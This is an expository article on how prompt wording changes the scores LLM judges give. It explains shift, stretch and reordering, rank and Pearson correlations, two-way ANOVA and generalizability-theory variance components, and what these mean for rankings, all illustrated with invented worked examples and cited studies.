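# Prompt wording and scores from language models: separating item, prompt and residual variance, and the effect on rankings

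## Scores from language models and what a change of wording can do to them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Most people use LLMs for writing and for answering questions, but researchers and companies also use them to measure things. For example, they give the model an essay, name a property and a scale, and record the number it returns. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) put the cost of scoring 18,796 short descriptions of work at about five dollars and the time at six hours, whereas surveys of human experts take months.

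The score a language model gives a text depends on both the text and how the researcher words the request. Statisticians can separate these influences with analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a set of scores by source.

### Essays, chatbot answers and job tasks

Schools and testing companies have tried for decades to grade essays by computer, most recently with language models. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had several models grade essays from three public collections. One collection holds 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which the models score for overall quality in whole numbers from 1 to 6. The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt, either of which a teacher could defend. The short one tells the model that it is an expert essay grader and gives it little beyond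 the scale. The long one describes the score levels, from "clear and consistent mastery" at 6 down to "severe flaws" at 1.

Chatbot developers have a similar problem, because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key and reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the use of a strong model to grade other models' answers, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge". In one variant, the grading model compares two answers and picks the better one. In another, single answer grading, it gives a single answer a score. Shifts in the scale mainly affect this scoring variant, which other authors call pointwise scoring, because picking a winner produces no scale.

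Economists want to know how much of the work in each occupation AI could help with or take over. The US occupational database O\*NET describes each occupation through short statements of the tasks its workers do. Espinal Maya had Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate every statement from 0 to 100 on the question "How much can generative AI help as a complementary tool?" A second question was about replacing the human altogether. Each occupation's score was the average of its task ratings, with more weight on the more important tasks.

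### Items, constructs and prompts

An *item* is one thing that a model scores, such as an essay, a chatbot's answer or a task statement. The *construct* is the property that the score is meant to measure, such as writing quality or how far AI can help with a task. A construct can't be measured directly. The score is evidence about it, and that evidence can be poor even when the number looks exact.

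An *LLM judge* is a language model used to score or compare items. The term can be confusing when models also produced the items. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) sensibly uses "judge" only for the model that makes the judgement, not the model whose output it judges.

The *scoring prompt* is the instruction that tells the judge what to score and on what scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, break the whole input to the judge into four components:

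- a description of the task
- the item
- a rubric, meaning a list of what each score stands for
- optionally, a reference answer with the score that it deserves

In their template, the judge writes feedback on the item and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The item changes between calls, and the reference answer and rubric can change with it. The instructions around these parts stay the same for every item, so their wording affects all the scores together.

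A *framing* is the way a scoring prompt puts its question. Espinal Maya tried four on the job tasks: how much AI helps, how much more productive it would make the worker, how the value of the work would change, and how resistant the task is to AI. The resistance question measures the opposite of the construct, so a high score on it counts as a low score on the original question. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) divides each job task into subtasks and uses three framings on each: the percentage of time AI could save, whether AI could do the work alone to a professional standard, and whether people have a durable advantage at it. It then subtracts the third score from 100 and averages the result with the other two to get the exposure score.

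### Why another researcher could have worded it differently

A team that has settled on a construct and a rubric still has to make choices about the prompt that the construct doesn't determine. It has to decide whether to list the score levels from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and whether to label them with digits or letters. Li and colleagues varied both. The team also has to choose a numerical scale and word the question. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1000 and the deliberately awkward 0.74 to 1.48, while holding the rest of the prompt fixed. A second team with the same aim would make other choices, and both sets would look reasonable in a methods section, though they might not be reported there. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calls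 them hidden implementation choices.

*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as a measuring instrument consisting of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and any threshold that turns scores into decisions. On this view, a check of the scores against human ratings covers only the combination that the researchers checked, and the result may not hold for the same model with a new prompt.

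Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 880 items to twenty-five judges in two wordings each. They found that, on average, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by more than repeating the same prompt did, in all four kinds of judgement they tested.

One of the mildest rewordings in *JudgeSense* replaces "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?" and keeps the same two permitted answers. Other changes of wording go further and change the construct, as when one prompt asks whether a model can help with a task and another asks whether the worker can hand the task over. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) draw this distinction in *The Delegation Divide*. A model may speed up a radiology report a great deal, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign the report. A model that could only talk helped little with reconciling a bank statement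 and a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole task. Prompts built on these two questions should give different scores, and the difference is not evidence of a fault in the judge.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, requires different wordings to measure the same construct, so a paraphrase that adds a criterion counts as a different instrument. Messing's requirements are stricter: variants must share the task or rubric, the content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. By that standard, changing the scale from 1–5 to 0–100 is more than a rewording. No list settles every case, though. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a given judge treats even "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms.

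### Shift, stretch and reordering

The table shows invented scores for four items, W, X, Y and Z, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column was calculated by stretching the prompt 1 scores and does not come from another prompt.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 1, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| X | 40 | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Y | 60 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Z | 80 | 95 | 60 | 95 |
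| Mean | 50 | 65 | 45 | 50 |

Every item scores 15 points higher with prompt 2 than with prompt 1. This is a pure *shift*, like a lenient examiner raising every mark by the same amount. The gaps between items don't change.

In the stretched column, each score is 1.5 times as far from the mean of 50 as it was under prompt 1. The mean stays the same, but the gap between neighbouring scores grows from 20 points to 30. Compression is the reverse, and halving the prompt 1 distances from the mean would give scores of 35, 45, 55 and 65. Kucia and colleagues use the term "score compression" when a model's scores are less spread out than human graders' scores for the same essays. They look for it by comparing standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from their mean.

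Under prompt 3, W now scores above X and Y above Z, although Y and Z both still score above W and X. This change in rank is called *reordering*. In an essay study, it could happen because the new wording mentions grammar, which would move a tidy essay with a thin argument above a better-argued one with many mistakes.

Prompt 3 also contains a shift, since its mean is 5 points lower than prompt 1's. Real rewordings usually mix these effects, so it helps to consider each one separately when deciding how to correct the scores. Anyone who has the prompt 1 scores for comparison can undo the shift in prompt 2 by subtracting 15, or the stretch in the last column by pulling each score back towards 50. No such rule repairs prompt 3. Adding 5 to every score brings the mean back to 50, but W stays above X, and multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change that order either.

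Real data can also vary in a way the table doesn't show, because a model may give a different score when it gets exactly the same prompt again. If each item is scored only once per prompt, a swap like the one between W and X might have nothing to do with the wording.

### Three measures of agreement

Researchers usually report the agreement between two columns of scores as a correlation, a number from −1 to +1. Three versions are common, and they are sensitive to different features of the scores.

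*Pearson's correlation* uses the scores themselves. For each item, it multiplies the score's difference from the column mean under one prompt by the difference under the other. It then adds up these products and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For prompts 1 and 3, the products add up to 1,400 and the sums of squares are 2,000 and 1,700, so the correlation is 1,400 / √(2,000 × 1,700), or about 0.76. It is exactly 1 for prompts 1 and 2, and also for prompt 1 and its stretched version. Pearson's correlation is 1 whenever multiplying one column by a positive number and adding a constant produces the other, so neither a shift nor an even stretch can lower it.

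*Spearman's rho* is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Counting from the lowest score, the ranks of W, X, Y and Z are 1, 2, 3, 4 under prompt 1 and 2, 1, 4, 3 under prompt 3. Each item has moved by one place. Where no two items tie, a short formula gives the result:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items. With four items and a sum of squared differences of 4, rho = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

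*Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of items that two prompts put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four items make six pairs. Prompts 1 and 3 put four of these in the same order and two, W–X and Y–Z, in opposite orders, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Rho is nearly twice as large for the same reordering, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

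For prompts 1 and 2, rho and tau are both 1 because the items are in the same order, even though every item's score differs between the two prompts. Correlations alone therefore don't show a shift in scores, so readers also need the means.

The rank measures differ from Pearson's correlation when a prompt compresses the scores unevenly. Suppose a prompt bunches the better items near the top and gives 20, 70, 80 and 85. The order is the same as under prompt 1, so rho and tau stay at 1, but Pearson's correlation drops to about 0.89. Ties can lower the rank measures even when no items change places. For example, a coarse scale might give W, X, Y and Z the scores 2, 3, 3 and 4, so that the judge no longer separates X from Y. The usual remedy is to give tied items the average of the ranks they would have taken and apply Pearson's formula to those ranks, which makes rho about 0.95. Tau-b, a version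 of Kendall's measure that allows for ties, is about 0.91. With 24,728 essays and six possible scores, roughly one pair in six must tie even if the judge uses all six scores equally often, and more if it uses some scores more often than others.

### When the order is enough and when the level matters

Kishore sorts the uses of scores by what they require. Ranking items requires only their order, as does a rank correlation between the scores and something else, such as the proficiency of the learners who wrote the texts. A Pearson correlation also depends on the relative size of the gaps between scores. Espinal Maya makes a related point about regression, where scores help to predict another quantity such as wages. If one model rates everything higher than another by a constant amount, the coefficients are the same once the researcher has standardised the scores, that is, rescaled them to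 a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Standardising also removes the difference when one model's scores are more spread out by a constant factor, but not when the models put the items in a different order.

Other uses depend on the absolute level of the scores. Kishore lists pass marks, comparisons with the average score of human raters, and comparisons between studies that used different prompts. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) adds student feedback and reward modelling, in which a model's scores are used to train another model.

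With a pass mark of 50, Y and Z pass under prompt 1. Under prompt 2, which ranks the items in the same order, X passes as well. Prompt 3 has a rho of only 0.6, yet Y and Z are again the items that pass, because each of its swaps was between two items on the same side of the mark. But if the best item wins a prize, Z wins under prompts 1 and 2, and Y wins under prompt 3. A stretch can also change which items pass, depending on the mark. With a mark of 40, X passes under prompt 1 and fails in the stretched column.

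Comparisons between studies are easier to get wrong, because each study can look sound on its own. If one team scores these four items with prompt 1 and another scores them with prompt 2, the published averages will be 50 and 65, and a reader who sees only the averages will think the second team's items are better. A change of wording can also shift a percentage that depends on a cut-off. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measure an occupation partly by the share of its task weight that the models rate at "partial delegation" or above. A wording that raised ratings by a level would increase that share even though the jobs were the same, possibly without changing the order of any occupations.

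## Splitting the variance of scores into item, prompt and residual parts

A correlation compares two prompts at a time and misses any shift between them. Analysis of variance takes all the prompts together and measures shifts and disagreements in the same units. It starts from a simple equation for a table in which each item has one score from each prompt:

score = grand mean + item effect + prompt effect + residual

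The grand mean is the average of all the scores. The effect of an item or a prompt is its average score minus the grand mean. The residual is what remains of a score after subtracting the grand mean, the item effect and the prompt effect. This is a *two-way* analysis of variance because the table sorts the scores by both item and prompt.

### The calculation on four items and three prompts

The invented scores for W, X, Y and Z under prompts 1, 2 and 3 will do as an example. The twelve scores average 53.3. W averages 28.3 over the three prompts, so its item effect is −25. Prompt 3 averages 45 over the four items, so its prompt effect is −8.3. For W under prompt 3, the first three terms therefore add up to 53.3 − 25 − 8.3 = 20. The actual score is 30, which leaves a residual of +10. The same subtraction for every cell gives this table:

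| Item | Item effect | Residual, prompt 1 | Residual, prompt 2 | Residual, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | −25 | −5 | −5 | +10 |
| X | −15 | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Y | +15 | −5 | −5 | +10 |
| Z | +25 | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Prompt effect | | −3.3 | +11.7 | −8.3 |

The residuals for prompts 1 and 2 are identical because prompt 2 only adds 15 points to every score, and the prompt effects account for all of that. Prompt 3 raises W and Y relative to X and Z, which is why those pairs changed places.

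The next step is to square the effects, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, and add them up over all twelve scores. Each item effect applies to three scores, so the *sum of squares* for items is 3 × (625 + 225 + 225 + 625) = 5,100. Each prompt effect applies to four scores, which gives 4 × (11.1 + 136.1 + 69.4) = 866.7. The squared residuals add up to 600. The total is 6,566.7, the same number we get by squaring each score's distance from the grand mean and adding the results. Items therefore account for 78% of the total, prompts for 13% and the residual for 9%.

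### From sums of squares to variance components

These shares describe only the twelve scores in the table. A researcher usually wants to know about other items and wordings too, and for that purpose sums of squares overstate the items' share. If the twelve scores were random numbers, the four item averages would still differ a little by chance, so the item sum of squares wouldn't be zero. On average, items would account for 27% of the total, prompts for 18% and the residual for 55%, even though neither items nor prompts had any effect.

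Those percentages come from the *degrees of freedom*, the number of values in each part that are free to vary. The four item effects must add up to zero, so only three are free. Two of the three prompt effects are free for the same reason, and so are 3 × 2 = 6 of the residuals, making eleven in all. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*. With random numbers, the three mean squares would be about equal. Here they are 1,700 for items, 433.3 for prompts and 100 for the residual.

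A mean square still contains some residual variation. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the values to expect on average:

- item mean square = residual component + number of prompts × item component
- prompt mean square = residual component + number of items × prompt component
- residual mean square = residual component

A *variance component* is the variance that one source contributes to a single score. Solving the three equations gives (1,700 − 100) / 3 = 533.3 for items, (433.3 − 100) / 4 = 83.3 for prompts, and 100 for the residual.

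| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 5,100 | 78% | 3 | 1,700 | 533.3 | 74% |
| Prompt | 866.7 | 13% | 2 | 433.3 | 83.3 | 12% |
| Residual | 600 | 9% | 6 | 100 | 100 | 14% |

The difference comes from residual variance that remains in the item averages. The variance of these averages is 566.7, which is 33.3 more than the item component, because averaging over three prompts still leaves a third of the residual variance of 100. This extra variance makes the items look more different than they are. In a table with many items and k prompts, the item sum of squares always includes about 1/k of the residual component, or about half of it with two prompts.

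The choice of statistic can matter in real studies. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models the same instructions and had them score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, on thirteen measures such as sentiment. The second factor is the language model instead of the prompt, but the arithmetic is the same. On average, the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, the models for 33.4% and the residual for 32.2%, calculated as shares of the variance components. Components in those proportions would correspond to sum-of-squares shares of about 41%, 30% and 29%, which would make the measure look noticeably better. Papers that report "the share of variance due to items" therefore need to specify which kind of share they use, and readers need to check that it is the same before comparing two papers.

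### What is in the residual

With one score per cell, W's +10 under prompt 3 may be item-by-prompt interaction, meaning that the wording favours W and would do so again on a rerun, or it may only be run-to-run noise. According to a Council of Europe text on the analysis of two-way tables, researchers can estimate only the sum of interaction and noise when they have one observation per cell.

Some or all of this sum may be a repeatable effect of the wording, so "residual noise", as many papers call it, is a misnomer. Boustanifar and Mansouri instead describe their residual as a mixture of idiosyncratic noise and systematic differences in how particular models read particular texts.

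Adding more factors does not separate the highest-order interaction from the error when each cell has only one score. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, crossed interviews with language models, instructions, answer formats and two versions of the transcript, with one score per cell, so the five-way interaction cannot be separated from the error. The same is true of the four-way interaction in Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which analyses how far model ratings of school lessons depart from pupils' learning gains.

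Repeated calls separate interaction from run-to-run noise. If the judge scores each item several times with the same prompt, the spread within a cell can only be noise. Suppose each number in the invented table were the average of two calls that always differed by 8 points. Two numbers 8 points apart have a variance of 32, so the noise variance of a single call is 32. Averaging two calls halves this to 16, and the remaining 84 of the residual's 100 must be interaction. For this reason, Messing uses one term for leftover differences between cells and another for differences between repeated calls in the same cell.

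Measuring run-to-run noise requires each repeat to be a new response from the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) requested three runs of every judgement, but at first 99.8% of the repeated cells were byte-for-byte identical, because the service that passed requests to the models was storing earlier replies and returning them again. Run-to-run noise therefore appeared to be zero, and anyone who hadn't checked the response identifiers would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

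#### Temperature zero

Researchers often try to remove noise by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. This makes the results of repeated calls more alike, but it doesn't change the prompt component or the interaction. A judge that always gives W a 20 with prompt 1 and a 30 with prompt 3 has no run-to-run noise, but its scores still depend on the wording.

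Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge whose scores were completely fixed once the wording was fixed. Repeating the same prompt would have given a perfect consistency of 1.000. An analysis with three wordings estimated the prompt variance component at 0.177 on average, close to the true value of 0.175. In a small pilot with 20 answers, a real judge also gave identical scores on both occasions, so the simulated case is plausible.

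Results from studies with real judges are consistent with this. Boustanifar and Mansouri ran all seven models at temperature zero, and about a third of the variance was still residual. Lin read off the probability of each permitted answer instead of sampling words, and re-running a sample of the prompts changed the total scores by a median of 0.003 points. Even the leftover five-way term in that study must therefore be almost entirely interaction.

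Messing adds that temperature zero can conceal uncertainty. If a model gives a probability of 51% to a score of 3 and 49% to a score of 4, it will answer 3 every time, and the researcher won't learn how close the decision was. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical replies. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure made test accuracy vary between runs at this setting, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

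### The item share and the average correlation between prompts

Sums of squares have a simple relation to the correlations between prompts, so a reader can calculate one from the other when a paper reports only one of them. The calculation uses the *covariance* of two columns, which is the sum of products from Pearson's formula divided by the number of items minus one. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both columns gives the correlation.

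Take n items and k prompts. Let V be the sum of the k column variances, and let C be the sum of the covariances between different columns, counting each pair twice. The variance of the item averages is then (V + C) / k², by the usual rule for the variance of an average. The item sum of squares is k(n − 1) times this:

item SS = (n − 1)(V + C) / k

Items and residual together make up all the variation that remains once the differences between column means are gone, which is the variation inside the columns:

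item SS + residual SS = (n − 1)V

Dividing the first line by the second gives

item SS / (item SS + residual SS) = (1 + C/V) / k

If all columns have the same spread, each covariance is simply the correlation times the common variance. There are k(k − 1) covariances and k variances, so C/V equals (k − 1) times the average correlation, and

item SS / (item SS + residual SS) = (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) / k

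In the invented table, the left side is 5,100 / 5,700, or 0.895. The three correlations are 1, 0.76 and 0.76, which average 0.84, so the right side is 0.893. The two sides differ slightly because the scores under prompt 3 are a little less spread out than those under the other prompts. Solving for the average correlation gives (k × share − 1) / (k − 1), where the share leaves out the prompt sum of squares.

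The formula also shows that if the prompts are unrelated, so that their average correlation is 0, the share is still 1/k, which is half with two prompts and a quarter with four. It falls below 1/k only if C is negative, meaning the covariances between prompts sum to less than zero. Some prompts must then rank the items in roughly opposite orders, strongly enough to outweigh any agreement among the rest. Both this lower limit and the general version of the formula with C and V hold whether or not the spreads are equal.

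Variance components give the same information in another form. The estimated item component equals the average covariance between prompts, so it is zero when the share is 1/k and negative when the share is lower.

For example, when the calculation includes only items W and X, the item component is 0, compared with 533.3 for all four items. X scores 20 points above W under prompts 1 and 2 and 10 points below it under prompt 3, so the positive and negative covariances cancel. The item sum of squares is still 150 out of 450, or a third of the total. The two calculations use the same judge and prompts and differ only in the items.

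A low item share may reflect the items as much as the judge. Zhu shows this for a related statistic, a reliability coefficient for checklists of yes-or-no questions. A simulated judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong in every condition, yet the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Almost any judge will produce a large item component on essays that range from terrible to excellent, but the same judge will look much worse on essays that have all passed an entrance test.

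### Several prompts, models and runs

Besides rewording prompts, a study may vary the language model and repeat calls. *Generalizability theory* extends the two-way analysis to such cases. According to Brennan, its defining treatment is a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, and the theory uses the tools of analysis of variance, but not for significance testing. It aims to estimate how much each source contributes to a single score. The theory also requires researchers to say in advance which measuring conditions, such as wordings and models, they would accept as equally good.

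With items, prompts, models and repeated runs, the equation becomes

score = grand mean + item + prompt + model + item × prompt + item × model + prompt × model + item × prompt × model + run

Here × marks an interaction. Each term except the grand mean has its own variance component, and Kishore estimates all eight in a worked example. The scores are simulated from variances that Kishore chose, so they illustrate the method and do not measure any real model. The items are 120 imaginary requests from learners of English asking a professor for more time. Three models rate each request from 0 to 5 with four prompts and five runs per prompt, which makes 7,200 scores.

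| Source | Meaning of the component | Variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Lasting differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Prompt | Some wordings are more lenient | 0.053 | 3.3% | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Model | Some models are more lenient | 0.077 | 4.8% | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Item × prompt | Wordings favour different requests | 0.052 | 3.2% | 0.041 to 0.068 |
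| Item × model | Models favour different requests | 0.154 | 9.5% | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Prompt × model | A wording makes one model more lenient than another | 0.009 | 0.5% | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Item × prompt × model | A wording favours some requests with one model only | 0.072 | 4.5% | 0.064 to 0.083 |
| Run | Repeated calls differ, plus unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% | 0.104 to 0.112 |

The prompt, model and prompt × model effects move all the requests up or down together. Only variation between runs and interactions that involve items can change the order of the requests. The intervals for prompts and models are wide, and the upper limit for prompts, 0.996, is nearly as large as the whole item component. Even with thousands of scores, the estimate of how much wordings differ rests on only four wordings. Zhu's simulation had the same problem with three wordings. The average estimate over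 200 simulated studies was close to the true prompt component of 0.175, but the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily give an estimate near zero or twice the true value.

Real data can look very different from this example. In Lin's study, language models read 189 interviews and filled in a depression questionnaire for each person. Lasting differences between the people, who are the items here, accounted for 10.5% of the variance. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% and the wording of the instruction for 7.7%, although some of the wordings also changed the rules of assessment.

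#### A study with only one prompt

Most studies use a single prompt and a single model, and some repeat the calls to check consistency. In Kishore's simulated data, the agreement between runs for one such combination is typically 0.93. Even with agreement this high, a request may score well only because it happens to suit that prompt and that model. The design can't separate the item component from the three interactions that involve items, so the apparent item component is their sum, 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 = 1.367. That is a quarter too large for anyone who wants the scores to hold for other prompts and models.

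Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". That report is about essay examinations, where the single "prompt" is often the essay question and the single rater may be an automated scoring program, but the algebra is the same. Replication doesn't help if every study has only one condition. A testing company may have found high agreement between raters for dozens of essay questions, but if it analysed each question separately, all those figures are too high for the same reason. An extra study, even a small one, can help if the same people or texts appear in at least two conditions.

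#### What the item component can't show

The item component contains everything common to the scores across prompts and models, including shared mistakes. Kishore built such a mistake into the simulation by making the models, but not the human raters, score longer requests higher. For each standard deviation of extra length, the gap between the models' and the humans' scores grew by 0.23 points. Partly because of this effect, the models' item component was larger than the humans', 1.089 against 0.871. Finding the mistake required comparing the models' scores with the human scores and with the length of the texts, because the variance table doesn't show it.

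### Fixed or random prompts and models

Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Prompts are *random* if they stand for a larger set of acceptable wordings, and *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the particular wordings used. Researchers can treat prompts as random without having sampled them at random. Brennan (2003) says the assumption of random sampling is seldom literally true and calls it a useful idealisation.

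Suppose that the whole residual in the invented table is interaction. If the three prompts are random, W's extra 10 points under prompt 3 are due to the chance choice of wording, and the item component is 533.3. If the prompts are fixed, W's true value is by definition its average over these three prompts. A third of the interaction variance then counts as real differences between items, which raises the item variance to 566.7, the variance of the four item averages calculated earlier.

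Kishore treats prompts as random and lets researchers choose whether to treat models as random or fixed. With four prompts, three models and one run, treating the models as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient (the share of variance that is signal when only the order matters) from 0.93 to 0.98 for the same scores. The higher figure is correct for the claim that these three models, as a panel, rank the requests consistently, but it doesn't support the claim that other capable models would do the same. Messing treats items and prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers deliberately choose which models to use as judges. Messing also treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose.

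This seems right for most studies. Few people care about four particular wordings for their own sake, and a reader repeating the work with the same construct will probably write a new one. One exception is a company that has used the same prompt for years and has no plans to change it.

### Missing scores and negative estimates

Subtracting mean squares is simple only if every cell has a score. Judges sometimes return text that a program can't read as a number. Boustanifar and Mansouri lost only 98 of 177,086 scores this way, but Zhu lost the output for 30 of 210 answers. Most researchers therefore use a *mixed model*, a statistical model that estimates all the components together. The usual method, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), finds the components that make the observed scores most probable, while allowing for the average also being estimated.

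For complete tables, REML and the mean squares normally give the same variance components. Kishore's estimates agreed to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the scores at random changed none of them by more than 0.001. In practice, scores may not be missing at random. Zhu's failures were concentrated in three questions, two of which lost all their answers, which no estimation method can restore.

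Estimating a variance from mean squares can give a negative number, even though a true variance can't be negative. This happens when the mean square for a source is smaller than the one the formula subtracts from it. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), which examines how the choice of judge biases evaluations, the estimated variance between repeated answers from the same chatbot was zero for Gemini and Claude on one set of questions. The paper explains that the formula can give a negative value in such cases and that the convention is to replace it with zero.

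Lin also reports the raw variance components. The component for the version of the transcript was −0.009, compared with 6.943 for the choice of model. Lin kept the negative values while solving for the other components and set them to zero only in the final table. Setting them to zero earlier would change the estimates that depend on them.

A slightly negative estimate usually means that the true component is tiny. A large negative estimate of the item component suggests a more serious problem. This component is the average covariance between prompts, so some prompts may be giving low scores to items that others score highly, perhaps because one prompt is worded to measure the opposite property. Replacing the estimate with zero would hide this problem, which is a good reason to publish the raw estimates.

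### Short scales

All these calculations treat scores as *interval* data, in which the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Scores on a five-point scale may only be *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount.

The ends of the scale cause a more concrete problem. Suppose one prompt gives four items the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more lenient prompt would add a point to each. The best item is already at the top of the scale, so the second set of scores is 3, 4, 5 and 5. The residual component is now 0.125, although it would be 0 if every score could rise by a point. An analysis of these scores alone can't separate the effect of the scale's limit from the residual, so a reader may mistake part of a uniform shift for an interaction between item and prompt. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution of the scores and checking the results with an ordinal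 mixed model whenever many scores lie at the ends.

Such a check can change the figures without changing the main conclusion. Messing analysed right and wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, in two ways. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance of the average score in the ordinary analysis and 71.4% in one designed for yes-or-no data. The share for prompt wording was small in both, but it more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.1%.

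Another option is to make the scores finer. Lin replaced each answer with an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so an even split between 2 and 3 counted as 2.5. Adding up eight of these averages gave a nearly continuous score from 0 to 24. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the steps of the original scale are equal.

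*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a graded response model, which does not assume equal steps between scores. Each item has one underlying quality, and each version of the prompt has its own thresholds, the levels of quality an item must reach to move up to the next score. These thresholds can be any distance apart, and a lenient prompt has low ones. Each version also has a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply its scores respond to quality. Because an item's underlying quality is the same under every version, the statistical model has no term for a wording that favours W over X. If two prompts consistently put W and X in opposite orders, the model can only treat one of those orders as chance. Measuring that kind of disagreement requires an ordinal model with an item-by-prompt term, and repeated calls to estimate it.

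## When a change of wording changes the ranking

A prompt effect is the same for every item that a judge scores with that prompt. Subtracting one item's score from another's removes it, and a ranking depends only on whether such differences are positive or negative. For items W and X under the same prompt,

score of X − score of W = (item effect of X − item effect of W) + (residual of X − residual of W)

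The grand mean and the prompt effect are part of both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, however large they are. If the scale were longer, prompt 2 in the invented table could add 500 points to every score instead of 15, and X would still lead W by 20.

The residuals don't cancel, because each item has its own. X's item effect is 10 points higher than W's, but under prompt 3 X's residual is −10 and W's is +10. This 20-point difference in residuals puts W 10 points ahead.

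In Kishore's simulated ratings, the prompts' average scores ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 5. This difference does not affect the order of the requests under any one prompt.

### Items scored under different prompts

The prompt effect cancels only if every item in the ranking was scored with the same prompt. But a team may revise its prompt halfway through a study, add new chatbots to a leaderboard months later with an updated judging prompt, or resend failed calls with a shorter prompt.

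Suppose prompt 2 gave scores 25 points higher than prompt 1, instead of 15. X would score 65 with prompt 2, and Y would still score 60 with prompt 1. A ranking based on these two scores would put X first, although Y scores 20 points higher than X when both get the same prompt.

When two items share a prompt, the error variance of the difference between their scores is twice the residual component, or 200 in the invented table. If each item gets its own randomly chosen prompt, the error variance is twice the sum of the residual and prompt components, or 367.

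Averages over several prompts have the same weakness when scores are missing. If W had no score from the lenient prompt 2, its average would be 25 instead of 28.3, even though W itself had not changed. A mixed model that includes prompt effects can correct for this. Subtracting each prompt's mean also works, but only if the sets of items scored with each prompt are equally good. It is safest to score some items with both prompts, which shows the size of the shift directly.

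### Stretch and imperfect correlation

Not all of the residual changes the order. Take two prompts whose scores have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation r, and subtract one column from the other. The variance of the differences is s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2. Halving it and rearranging gives

half the variance of the differences = ½ × (s1 − s2)² + s1 × s2 × (1 − r)

A shift adds the same amount to every difference, so it doesn't affect their variance. With two prompts, the left side of the formula equals the residual mean square. The formula therefore splits the residual into a stretch term, which is zero when the two spreads are equal, and a correlation term, which is zero when r is 1.

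The table compares prompt 1 with four other columns of scores. The last is the unevenly compressed set of 20, 70, 80 and 85.

| Prompt 1 compared with | Stretch term | Correlation term | Total | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Prompt 1, stretched | 83 | 0 | 83 | None |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 148 | 150 | W–X and Y–Z |
| Uneven compression | 8 | 87 | 95 | None |

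The stretched column produces a residual more than half as large as prompt 3's without changing any item's rank. A large residual, or even a large interaction confirmed by repeated calls, therefore doesn't prove that the items were reordered. The last row shows that the correlation term doesn't prove it either, because the term measures departure from a straight line, and scores that follow a rising curve keep the items in the same order. Testing for reordering requires a rank correlation.

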